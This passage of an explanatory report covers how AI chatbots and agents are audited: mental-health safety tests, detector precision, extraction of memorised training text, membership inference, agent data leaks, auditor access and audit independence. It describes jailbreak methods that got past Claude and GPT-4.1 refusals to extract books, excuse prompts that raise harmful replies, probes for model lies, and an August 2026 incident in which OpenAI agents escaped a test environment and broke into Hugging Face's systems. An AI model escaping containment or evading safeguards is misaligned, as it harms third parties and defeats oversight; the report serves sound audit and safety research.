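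Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, reran the Center's prompts on three newer OpenAI models, first unchanged and then with the excuse that they were for a presentation. The table gives the share of harmful replies in each case.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12% / 13% | 44% / 54% | 29% / 23% |
| Eating disorders | 18% / 34% | 58% / 83% | 54% / 52% |
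| Substance use | 31% / 45% | 54% / 69% | 45% / 43% |

Newer models were not steadily safer. The excuse worked well on GPT-5.1 but not on GPT-5.2, so an auditor can't assume that an excuse that works on one version will work on the next.

Most of these researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for mental health support. Ash did far better than OpenAI's models on the Center's prompts, giving harmful replies to 0.4% of the self-harm prompts that offered no excuse. But it directly answered only 5% of McBain's lowest-risk questions and 27% of those in the next category, which includes how to help a suicidal friend. Ash may have replied with a caring question instead, which counts as indirect, but part of its safety record still seems to come from answering very little.

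### Long conversations

Cantor's, Weilnhammer's and Ramaswamy's teams all judged replies to a single message. Real users talk for longer, and OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

To measure this, an auditor can ask the same question in a new conversation and again after, say, 50 other messages, then compare the replies. The auditor can also grade every reply and record where the first harmful one occurs. A longer conversation contains more replies that could be harmful, and the risk in each reply probably also changes as the conversation develops.

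Tests of triage need a different design, because a good adviser asks questions. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 37% of free-text replies included a question for the patient, and 60% gave advice that was conditional on facts the model didn't have. They propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that every model that asks for a fact gets the same answer. A second model could play the patient with less work, but simulated users tend to be unrealistically agreeable.

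Published results on long conversations conflict. The Center's researchers got ChatGPT to produce harmful material. But when Stamatis and colleagues reran an older test, in which a user tries over several messages to extract information about suicide methods, OpenAI's models almost never provided it. The models may have improved, or the test may have become too familiar to be useful.

### Whether invented scenarios exaggerate harm

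OpenAI's objection to the Mount Sinai study applies to all these tests, because nobody knows how often real users send such messages. This is a good reason not to read the Center's 82% as a rate of harm among teenagers.

Invented scenarios can also make a chatbot look better than it is. Few people in a crisis would write messages like those in the psychiatric test, which had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the right decision. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. The models identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, partly because they left out important details.

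Few studies compare invented and real cases directly. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested models that choose a triage level without writing text. The best were right on 72% of 233 invented cases and agreed with an existing algorithm on 56% of 10,000 real ones. These figures aren't comparable, because the real cases may have been harder and the algorithm could be wrong.

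Stamatis and colleagues came closest to studying real use, auditing 20,000 conversations with the chatbot Ash. An AI model flagged 800 that might involve suicide or self-harm. Ash's own detector had caught 456 of these, and clinicians read the other 344. The clinicians confirmed a risk in 80, and in 77 of those Ash had given crisis resources without being prompted by the detector. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

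This is encouraging, and the conversations contained language that a test author would be unlikely to invent, such as one user's private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. But the clinicians read none of the 19,200 conversations that the judge had passed. Even if they had read 300 of these and found no missed risk, up to 1% of the 19,200, or about 190, could still have contained one. The results also come from a specialised product audited mainly by its maker, and may not apply to ChatGPT.

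Severe failures are also rare in realistic samples. Lethality questions like the one Gemini answered 83 times might come up once in many thousands of conversations, so failures on them would barely change an average over real use. An auditor therefore needs invented scenarios to find such failures, as well as real conversations to estimate how often they occur in practice.

### Monitoring after release

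OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that another 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 560,000 people according to Medical Economics. These figures do not measure the quality of OpenAI's replies to these users.

No company can have people read every conversation, so developers use automatic detectors. If 0.1% of a million conversations are harmful, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones.

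| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not harmful | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. As with the sepsis alarm, precision is low because the problem is rare. Reviewers would need about 900 hours to read all the flags at five minutes each. Using the number of flags to estimate the rate of harm would also give 1.1%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

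If a slower, more accurate second check keeps 95% of the correct flags and removes 95% of the wrong ones, 855 correct and about 500 wrong flags remain, and precision rises to 63%. The second check also misses another 45 cases, and the gain in precision is smaller if both stages tend to make the same mistakes. Ash's detector has two stages of this kind.

Missed cases are harder to count. Only about one in 9,900 of the conversations the detector did not flag is harmful, so reviewers reading a random sample would probably find none. They can find more by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, or by running a different detector on the same data, as Stamatis and colleagues did with their model judge.

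Users can also report harmful replies, but this helps only if someone reads the reports. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says it sent OpenAI 20 such reports and got no response to 19 of them (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*).

How precise a detector has to be depends on what happens when it flags a conversation. Showing a crisis line to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so 8% precision may be good enough for a banner. But ChatGPT can also alert parents, and at that precision 11 of every 12 alerts would be mistaken. Each mistaken alert would reveal something a teenager had said in private. A stricter threshold would reduce these mistakes but miss more children at risk. In the Center's newest test, the alerts varied across four countries and did not consistently pick up risky conversations.

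## Leaked data: training text and confidential records

A chatbot can give away private information in its replies as well as in alerts to parents. An auditor who finds a stranger's phone number in a reply has to work out where it came from. For a chatbot like the invented clinic's, there are four possible sources:

| Source | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training text that the model memorised | A number from a web page used in training | Remove it from the data, or change how the model trains |
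| Hidden instructions from the developer | The doctors' private emergency line | Keep secrets out of the instructions |
| Documents the system can retrieve | Another patient's record | Limit what the search tool can open |
| Other users' information | Something another patient typed yesterday | Keep each user's conversations and stored details apart |

A fix for one source of leaks may not work for another. If the clinic deletes a patient's record, its search tool can no longer find it, but a model trained on the record may still be able to reproduce it.

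### Extracting memorised text

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text, and it can store some passages word for word. Getting it to reproduce such a passage is called extraction. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted passages from ChatGPT. With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of its output belonged to long passages copied from the web, so it appeared to leak very little. They then found an unusual kind of request that made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce training text about 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, some of which contained private individuals' contact details.

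OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens (words or word fragments), or about 38 words. They chose that length after checking how far new news articles overlap with older text by chance. Apart from quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that to be safe.

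This method undercounts because the comparison text can lack passages that were in the training data. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 memorised, while the automatic comparison had found 70. They told OpenAI about the weakness and waited 90 days before publishing.

### Whole books from commercial models

Two years later, in *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover much longer texts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tested 13 books, 11 of them still under US copyright, in August and September 2025. To check their method, they also tried a novel published that July, after all four models had finished training. If a model had reproduced that novel, the method would have been flawed.

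The researchers gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. Gemini and Grok did, but Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent them randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 per book, until one got past the safeguards. If the reply roughly matched the book, they repeatedly asked the model to continue. They supplied no further text from the book, so any long match had to come from the model.

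A match also had to be long enough to rule out coincidence. A program first found runs of identical words, joined those separated by no more than two words, and discarded anything shorter than 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and kept only passages with at least 100 matching words. If a model reproduced 60 words, got one wrong, then reproduced another 50, that counted as 110 words. Two 60-word runs with 30 wrong words between them did not count. The score was the number of matching words divided by the length of the book.

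These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Altered requests needed | Cost of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, though Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* was still about 3,700 words. No model got past the opening of the new novel or of *The Duchess War*, one of the 13 books.

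The table doesn't show which model memorises most, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings for each model to get as much text as they could and reported the best single run. They also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known to have memorised, so readers can infer little about an average book from the results.

They are even weaker evidence about an average person's private records. Nasr and colleagues found that models reproduce heavily duplicated text more readily, and famous novels appear on the web many times. A letter that appears once in the training data is probably much harder to extract.

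Ahmed and colleagues told the four developers about their results on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message, and the paper mentions no reply from xAI. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot's menu. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

Whether a model can reproduce its training text also matters in court. In two US copyright cases in 2025, the judges noted that the writers suing had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that text memorised inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, and OpenAI appealed.

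### Planting secrets in the training data

A developer can measure memorisation more precisely by planting a secret in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) call such secrets canaries in *The Secret Sharer*. The developer might add the sentence "The door code is" followed by six random digits. The code is useless for any other task, so a model that has learned it has memorised it.

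After training, the developer has the model rate how likely it considers each of the million possible codes, and ranks them. The measure of memorisation is called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

| Rank of the true code among a million | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0 bits |

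Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker would need if they tried the most likely codes first. If the model had learned nothing about the code, an exposure of 10 or more would occur in only about one in a thousand tests.

Ranking can reveal a secret that the model would not produce when asked to finish the sentence. In one experiment, Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted a nine-digit number in the training text, and the model ranked it first among a billion possibilities. The number began with 2, but the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so always choosing the most likely next digit would not have produced the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same measure on newer models because the measure detects slight memorisation that tests of generated text miss.

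Google used canaries to test Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of people. The model did not measurably memorise secrets that appeared once in a billion training sequences. Even a phrase planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only about 10, too low for the researchers' methods to extract it. This is good evidence about rare phrases in that model, but a small translation model in the same study fully memorised a number it had been given four times. Each developer therefore has to test its own model and training method.

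This test requires adding text to the training data, which an independent auditor usually cannot do without the developer's cooperation. Interpreting a score also requires knowing its maximum, since an exposure of 13 is nearly the maximum for a four-digit code but far below it for a nine-digit number.

### Was this record in the training data?

Merely revealing that a record was in the training data can do harm. If a hospital trained a model on the files of its HIV patients, anyone who could confirm that a neighbour's file was among them would learn the neighbour's diagnosis. Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a record was in the training data. The simplest method checks how well the model predicts the record's text, because models tend to predict text they have trained on better than new text. It classifies records that score above a threshold as training data.

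Average accuracy is a poor guide to how much a membership inference attack threatens privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everybody else. The second has a 50.05% chance of being right about any given person. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but the first seriously violates the privacy of that 0.1%, while the second is practically useless.

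A real attack on an image classifier had a similar problem. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time about the images it was most confident were in the training data.

An auditor should fix the false positive rate of a membership inference attack at a low level, such as 1% or 0.1%, and measure how many people in the training data the attack identifies. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates had records in the training data. An attack that identifies half of them with a false positive rate of 10% names 500 people correctly and 9,900 wrongly. One that identifies only 5% of them with a false positive rate of 0.01% names 50 people correctly and about 10 wrongly. The second attack is a greater threat to the people it names, because about five in six of them were in the training data.

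Membership inference attacks on large language models have mostly been weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to compare how models behave with and without a given text in their training data. The AUC still stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way. When one model saw half as much text twice, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, which suggests that repetition increases the risk. They also found no correlation between how well membership inference worked and whether they could extract text, so an auditor can't substitute one test for the other.

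In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks needing less computation could distinguish texts a model had already seen at a certain point in its training from texts it would see only later. None did significantly better than chance on average. At a false positive rate of 1%, they identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of the texts the model had already seen, compared with 1% for guessing.

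This method avoids a mistake that made earlier attacks look more accurate than they were. A popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Wang and colleagues cite a simple word-counting program that identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5% without access to the model. The program was telling old articles from new ones, and the attacks may have been doing much the same.

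The models in these two studies were small, with at most 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 32 billion and matched members and non-members closely for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best attacks had an average AUC of 0.68, but results varied widely between datasets. The more effective attacks averaged 0.90 on one set of worked maths solutions and 0.50, no better than chance, on one set of chatbot conversations.

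The risk seems higher when an organisation fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further) on its own data. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.83 for its attack across six datasets. On one of them, the attack identified 19.8% of the texts used in fine-tuning, at a false positive rate of 1%. The weak results for general training data are therefore little reassurance for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes.

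### Hidden instructions, documents and other users

For the other three sources, the auditor can usually plant a secret without retraining anything, as the clinic did with its invented patient. For the hidden instructions, the developer can add a distinctive phrase. Testing is harder for an outsider who can't plant a phrase, because a chatbot asked for its instructions may invent plausible ones. If the same text appears in several separate conversations, it is more likely to be genuine, but only the developer can confirm it.

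Confidential documents are a bigger problem for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. An agent may need a confidential file to do its job and then send part of it to the wrong person. In July 2025, government bodies from nine members of the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, published a joint test of agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The stated purpose of the network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) is to build better, shared ways to test agents.

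The Singaporean and South Korean institutes then tested for leaks more closely, checking whether agents could complete common tasks correctly without leaking data (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The test used 12 tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and covered five kinds of risk (Singapore AISI, full report, 2026). These included failing to recognise that something is sensitive, such as a password, and failing to distinguish colleagues from outsiders. An auditor has to grade these two failures separately from the task itself, because an agent can complete the task and still leak data, for example by emailing a perfect summary to the wrong company.

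The institutes warn that human and automated graders may disagree about such cases. A salary belongs in a message to the payroll department but not in one to the whole office. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this idea contextual integrity. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) explains that privacy in this sense depends on whether information moves in ways that suit its context, not on whether it is secret.

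*HEAMS* (2026) tests this with 729 tasks in which an assistant may share some personal details but not others. It compares several ways of giving the assistant a memory:

| Assistant's memory | Disallowed details shared | Allowed details shared | Tasks with a helpful answer and no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 26% | 33% |
| Stored details placed in the prompt | 51% | 97% | 29% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 50% | 85% | 23% |
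| MilaMem, another memory system | 35% | 63% | 31% |
| MilaMem, recalling only what the task needs | 17% | 57% | 46% |

With all the details in the prompt, the assistant was very helpful but shared half of the details it should have withheld. It gave a helpful answer without a leak slightly less often than an assistant with no memory did. Restricting MilaMem to necessary details halved its leaks and made it omit only a few more of the details it was allowed to share. It still leaked something in about a third of the tasks, which would be far too often for a medical or legal assistant.

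To test for leaks between users, an auditor can open two accounts, tell the assistant a made-up secret in one, and try to retrieve it from the other. This should never work if the system keeps the accounts separate. Leaks are harder to judge when colleagues share an assistant on purpose. *PiSAs* (2026) tests agents that serve several people and write to a memory that all of them can read. It also measures whether the agents gather the information a task requires.

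### Scanning outputs

When an auditor hasn't planted the secret, software has to search the outputs for anything that looks private. Pattern matching finds text with a fixed form, such as email addresses, card numbers and phone numbers. Name recognition uses a trained model to mark people, places and organisations. Nasr and colleagues combined pattern matching with a language model, which also found birthdays, social media accounts and email addresses with "AT" and "DOT" spelled out.

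Both methods miss a lot. A pattern written for American phone numbers may miss a Norwegian one, or one that a chatbot writes out in words or splits across two replies. Name recognition can miss an unfamiliar name, or one that is also an ordinary word, such as Rose. Neither method reliably catches a description like "the only dentist in the village is being treated for alcoholism", which contains no name or number but would identify the person to neighbours. An auditor can estimate how much a scanner misses by hiding known examples of each kind among the outputs and counting how many it finds.

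A scanner also flags things that aren't leaks, including names of politicians and invented phone numbers. Suppose a chatbot gives a phone number for a named accountant. Finding that the number is in service proves little, because many invented numbers will belong to somebody. The auditor has to check three things:

- Does the number belong to that accountant? If not, the chatbot probably made up the connection. This is a false statement, and it may bother whoever does have the number, but it doesn't reveal the accountant's details.
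- Did the system have access to it? The auditor looks for the name and number together in the training data, instructions, documents and stored conversations. If a version of the system without the suspected source gives the same number, the chatbot must have got it elsewhere.
- Is it public? A number from the accountant's own website is a public fact. A home number from a hacked database is a leak even if anyone can now download it.

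Nasr and colleagues searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for personal details and checked any they found against their collection of web text. About 17% of the outputs contained memorised personal details. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 86% contained real ones. Some of the remaining 14% may also have contained real details, because the collection lacked much of the text that ChatGPT had memorised. The outputs came from a deliberate attack, so these percentages don't describe ordinary conversations.

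### When an attack finds nothing

A model may have memorised text that an auditor fails to extract. GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing Harry Potter at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the books they tested by starting again at the beginning of each chapter and repeating requests the model had refused. Some identical requests succeeded later.

Nasr and colleagues tested this more directly with 1,000 long passages that ChatGPT had already reproduced under attack. They gave it the beginning of each passage and asked for the rest. It completed only 3.5% exactly, while a related OpenAI model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. The chatbot training had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it, so an auditor who used only ordinary prompts would have concluded that ChatGPT was safe.

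Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks the auditor tries. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006. It limits how much any single record can change the outcome of training. For every possible result:

probability of the result with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without it

A smaller value of ε (epsilon) gives a stricter guarantee. In practice, the developer limits how far each record can shift the model during training, then adds random noise to hide the remaining effect. Most practical versions also allow a tiny extra probability, called δ, which the examples below leave out.

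Suppose a six-digit code appears in only one training record. An attacker using a model that wasn't trained on that record has a one in a million chance of guessing the code on the first try. If the developer uses differential privacy with ε = 3, training on the record can raise that chance to at most about 20 in a million. This limit holds for any prompt the attacker uses, including kinds not yet invented.

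The same formula limits membership inference, because an attack can't catch a larger share of members than e^ε times its false positive rate:

| ε | Most members an attack can catch at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 8 | Nearly all |

A developer that advertises differential privacy without stating ε promises very little. At ε = 8, for example, the mathematical guarantee provides almost no protection, although real attacks may still fail.

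The guarantee also covers only what the developer counts as one record. If each email is one record and someone's address appears in 50 emails, the limit for the address is 50 times as loose, so an ε of 0.1 becomes 5. The guarantee applies only to training, so a model trained with perfect privacy can still output a confidential file that its search tool has opened.

The main argument against adding noise is that it makes models less accurate. In *The Secret Sharer*, differential privacy, which adds noise during training, was the only defence that completely stopped models from memorising the planted secrets, and it made them somewhat less useful. That loss seems acceptable for a model trained on medical notes, but it is harder to justify for one trained on published encyclopedias.

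An auditor still has to check that the developer applied the method correctly, and attacks can help. If a membership test identifies clearly more people than the formula allows, the training code or the stated ε must be wrong. If it doesn't, there may still be a mistake, and the auditor would need to read the code to find it.

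## What an auditor needs to see, and who may audit

An auditor needs the training code to check a developer's claim about differential privacy, but only an ordinary account to run a paired test on a chatbot. Auditors and companies mostly argue about this kind of access, though an auditor also needs data (enough inputs to test) and computing power to analyse the answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much each of the three improves an audit, and whether more of one can make up for a lack of another.

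### Measuring what each resource adds

The researchers chose tasks whose correct answers they already knew and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They tested every combination of the number of queries and the level of access to the model. For example, a probe might get 100 queries and only the model's final answers, or 100 queries and some of the model's internal values. They scored each probe on cases it had not seen.

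Combinations of access and number of queries that produce the same score form a line, like a contour on a map. If the line runs from little access and many queries to much access and few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. If extra queries never raise the score, they can't replace access.

The researchers first gave the probe only the model's answer, then added the raw score or word probabilities behind it. Next they added, one at a time, the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate values it computes between input and output. They started with the layer nearest the output.

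| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor has to find out | The difference between two groups' average scores | Whether the developer passed off an answer to another input as the real one | Whether a chatbot is lying |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
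| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

For the fairness gap, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points if the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The benefit of the larger probe's extra computing power may be partly due to the experiment's design, since a real auditor can estimate this gap by counting decisions, which takes almost no computing.

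The researchers created substituted answers by replacing the model's answer for each input with its answer for a similar input that it had decided the other way. A vendor could likewise answer a question about a rejected applicant with the result for a nearly identical accepted one. A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries it got. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added 0.06 and the first hidden layer added 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains information about the input that later layers have lost.

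The lies came from a public dataset in which models answered whether simple statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and got a statement wrong that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions. These are its average AUCs:

| | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
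| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One hidden layer was therefore worth slightly more than 30 times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies the probe could already detect fairly well from the text.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model picks a different answer under pressure from the user, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47. More training data usually made these results slightly worse. The probes may have learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie rather than lying itself. An auditor with deep access could therefore report an excellent detection rate that wouldn't hold for the lies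 that matter in practice.

The numbers shouldn't be used to write rules. The classifiers in the first two tasks each had only five inputs and 865 parameters, and the researchers trained them on artificial data. The paper's contour charts show the best of 64 runs, but a real auditor has no answer key to identify the best one. The experiment also didn't test access to a model's weights and training data. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with both found a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. The general pattern is easier to trust than the exchange rates, because it follows from what each task requires. An auditor can measure a gap in outputs from the outputs alone, but can't tell from them where an answer came from.

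### How many people a fairness estimate needs

An auditor who compares two groups' selection rates gets a slightly different gap from every sample. If each group has n people and the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The margin is widest when both rates are 50%, where the formula shortens to 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For a margin of three percentage points, n has to be about 2,100.

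| Margin of error | People needed in each group, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 190 |
| 5 points | 770 |
| 3 points | 2,100 |
| 1 point | 19,200 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. If the system selects only about 10% of each group, 770 people per group are enough for a margin of three points. But at that rate a three-point gap could mean 10% against 7%, an impact ratio of 0.7, so the auditor would want a narrower margin.

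These numbers apply to each comparison separately. The average position in the pymetrics records attracted 2,404 applications across all groups, so even an auditor with the complete records and full access to the model could only roughly measure the gap at a typical position.

A paired test needs far fewer queries because the two candidates differ only in name. If 5% of pairs get different answers, about 210 pairs give a margin of error of three percentage points. But the test measures only the effect of the name, not how real applicants fare.

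### When the auditor gets a fairer system than the public

All these calculations depend on the auditor and the public using the same system. A company might recognise an auditor by the account, or by inputs that look like a test, and send those requests to a fairer version. It might also hand over a selection of past decisions that looks balanced. Researchers call this fairwashing. Access to hidden layers helps an auditor detect substituted answers, but it would probably not expose a separate, fairer model run for the auditor, because that model's answers would match its internal values.

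Auditors can use decisions collected from ordinary users to check whether the official audit channel treats applications the same way. Suppose 1,000 people give an auditor the applications they sent to a lender and the decisions they received, and the auditor resubmits the same applications through the channel. The channel approves 80 people whom the lender had rejected, and rejects only five whom it had approved. Before concluding that the channel treats applications differently, the auditor has to rule out a model update and random variation, for example by having some users apply again. The volunteers don't need to resemble the lender's customers, because the auditor is comparing two decisions on the same application.

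*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for several organisations to pool such evidence without sharing anyone's file. A hospital, an employer and a charity each query a language model with their own real cases and pass on only four numbers: how many people from group A they asked about, how many of those got a positive decision, and the same two figures for group B. The auditors add up the counts and use the totals to compute a single gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions.

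Adding up the auditors' counts matters because their individual results can vary widely. In one simulation with 20 auditors, the middle 90% of their separate estimates covered a range of 0.14 when their cases were similar and 1.81 when the cases were very different. Many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction. The pooled counts give the exact gap for all the cases together. But the same kind of pooling hid the failing positions at pymetrics, so it suits a single system that makes one kind of decision, such as flagging abusive comments, better than hiring software used for hundreds of jobs.

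The method also lets dishonest auditors distort the result, because nobody can check another participant's counts. In a test on comments about Christians and Muslims, where the true gap was 0.23, two dishonest auditors among 22 were enough to make the model look fair. To defend against this, Biswas and colleagues limit how many queries each auditor can report per round and give less weight to anyone whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones. Dishonest auditors tend to be less consistent because they have to keep adjusting their numbers to cancel out everyone else's, whereas honest auditors draw on the same cases every time. With this defence, a clearly unfair model never passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. The defence was less effective for models close to the fairness limit.

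The threat they consider is a corrupt auditor, however, and they assume that the company can't tell audit queries from normal traffic. That is plausible when hospitals and employers send real cases from their usual accounts, but much less so when an auditor sends thousands of invented CVs from a new account.

### Trade secrets, privacy and the right to publish

Companies resist deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. The concern is legitimate, but it also applies to ordinary queries. Goyal and colleagues point out that outsiders have used such queries to work out features of a model's design, copy its abilities into another model and extract its training text. A company that sells access to the public has already accepted some of this risk, and a few named auditors under contract may add little to it.

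Privacy can conflict with an audit more directly, because fairness tests need sensitive details such as race and health. The audited organization can run the tests itself and share only the totals, as Amsterdam did, but then the auditor has to trust the organization it is investigating.

An investigation in August 2026 shows how far a company can control an audit. AI agents belonging to OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three METR researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report.

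The investigators also depended on OpenAI for computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The model they used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. None of this shows that the findings were wrong. But a small non-profit could hardly have paid that much itself, and an auditor who needs the company's permission, premises and credits is in a weak position to insist on asking more questions.

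*SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes terms proposed by Anthropic that would give evaluators more freedom. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report and have access to its most capable models. They couldn't copy or disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, but could otherwise publish what they liked, including complaints about the developer's conduct and about what it had cut from the public report. This seems a better compromise than letting the company edit the findings, because it protects particular secrets without giving the company a general veto. Evaluators and developers could still disagree about what counts as confidential.

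### Inside the company or outside it

Some developers now favour embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for long periods. Anthropic announced such an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture in September 2026. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want independent auditors stationed at the companies building the most advanced models.

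An embedded evaluator can see systems before release, read internal records and notice when a company's account doesn't match its practice. But evaluators who share an office with the staff, and may hope for another contract or a job, can lose the independence they need to write a damaging report. Outsiders risk less by criticizing the company, and many of them can test the same product and check each other's work, but they may miss problems that don't appear in the outputs.

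The experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests dividing the work between outsiders and insiders by task. Outsiders with enough data can measure a fairness gap without seeing inside the model, but only someone with access can find out whether a developer substitutes answers. An insider could also confirm that the outsiders are testing the version the public gets, which would remove the main weakness of their results.

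Anthropic suggests paying for audits through government funding or a common pool, so that no auditor depends on one developer. A pool would make auditors less likely to lose their next contract over a harsh report, provided that the developers paying into it don't choose the auditors.

### The charge of audit-washing

A weak audit may be worse than none if it gives a harmful system a clean record. The German Marshall Fund calls this "audit-washing" and compares it to companies' advertising of trivial environmental measures. One of its examples is an outside assessment of Google's privacy programme, which suggested perfect compliance while courts were ruling against the company. One ruling suggested Google had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessors had measured Google against its own goals instead of an outside standard.

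The Fund's longest example is a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned in 2018 from a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union and a civil rights lawyer. Their 89-page final report, published in 2020, described some of the company's decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company would adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and nobody could make it do more. The auditors had been independent and frank, so "washing" is an odd word for their work, but the audit lacked a standard that Facebook could fail and a consequence for failing it.

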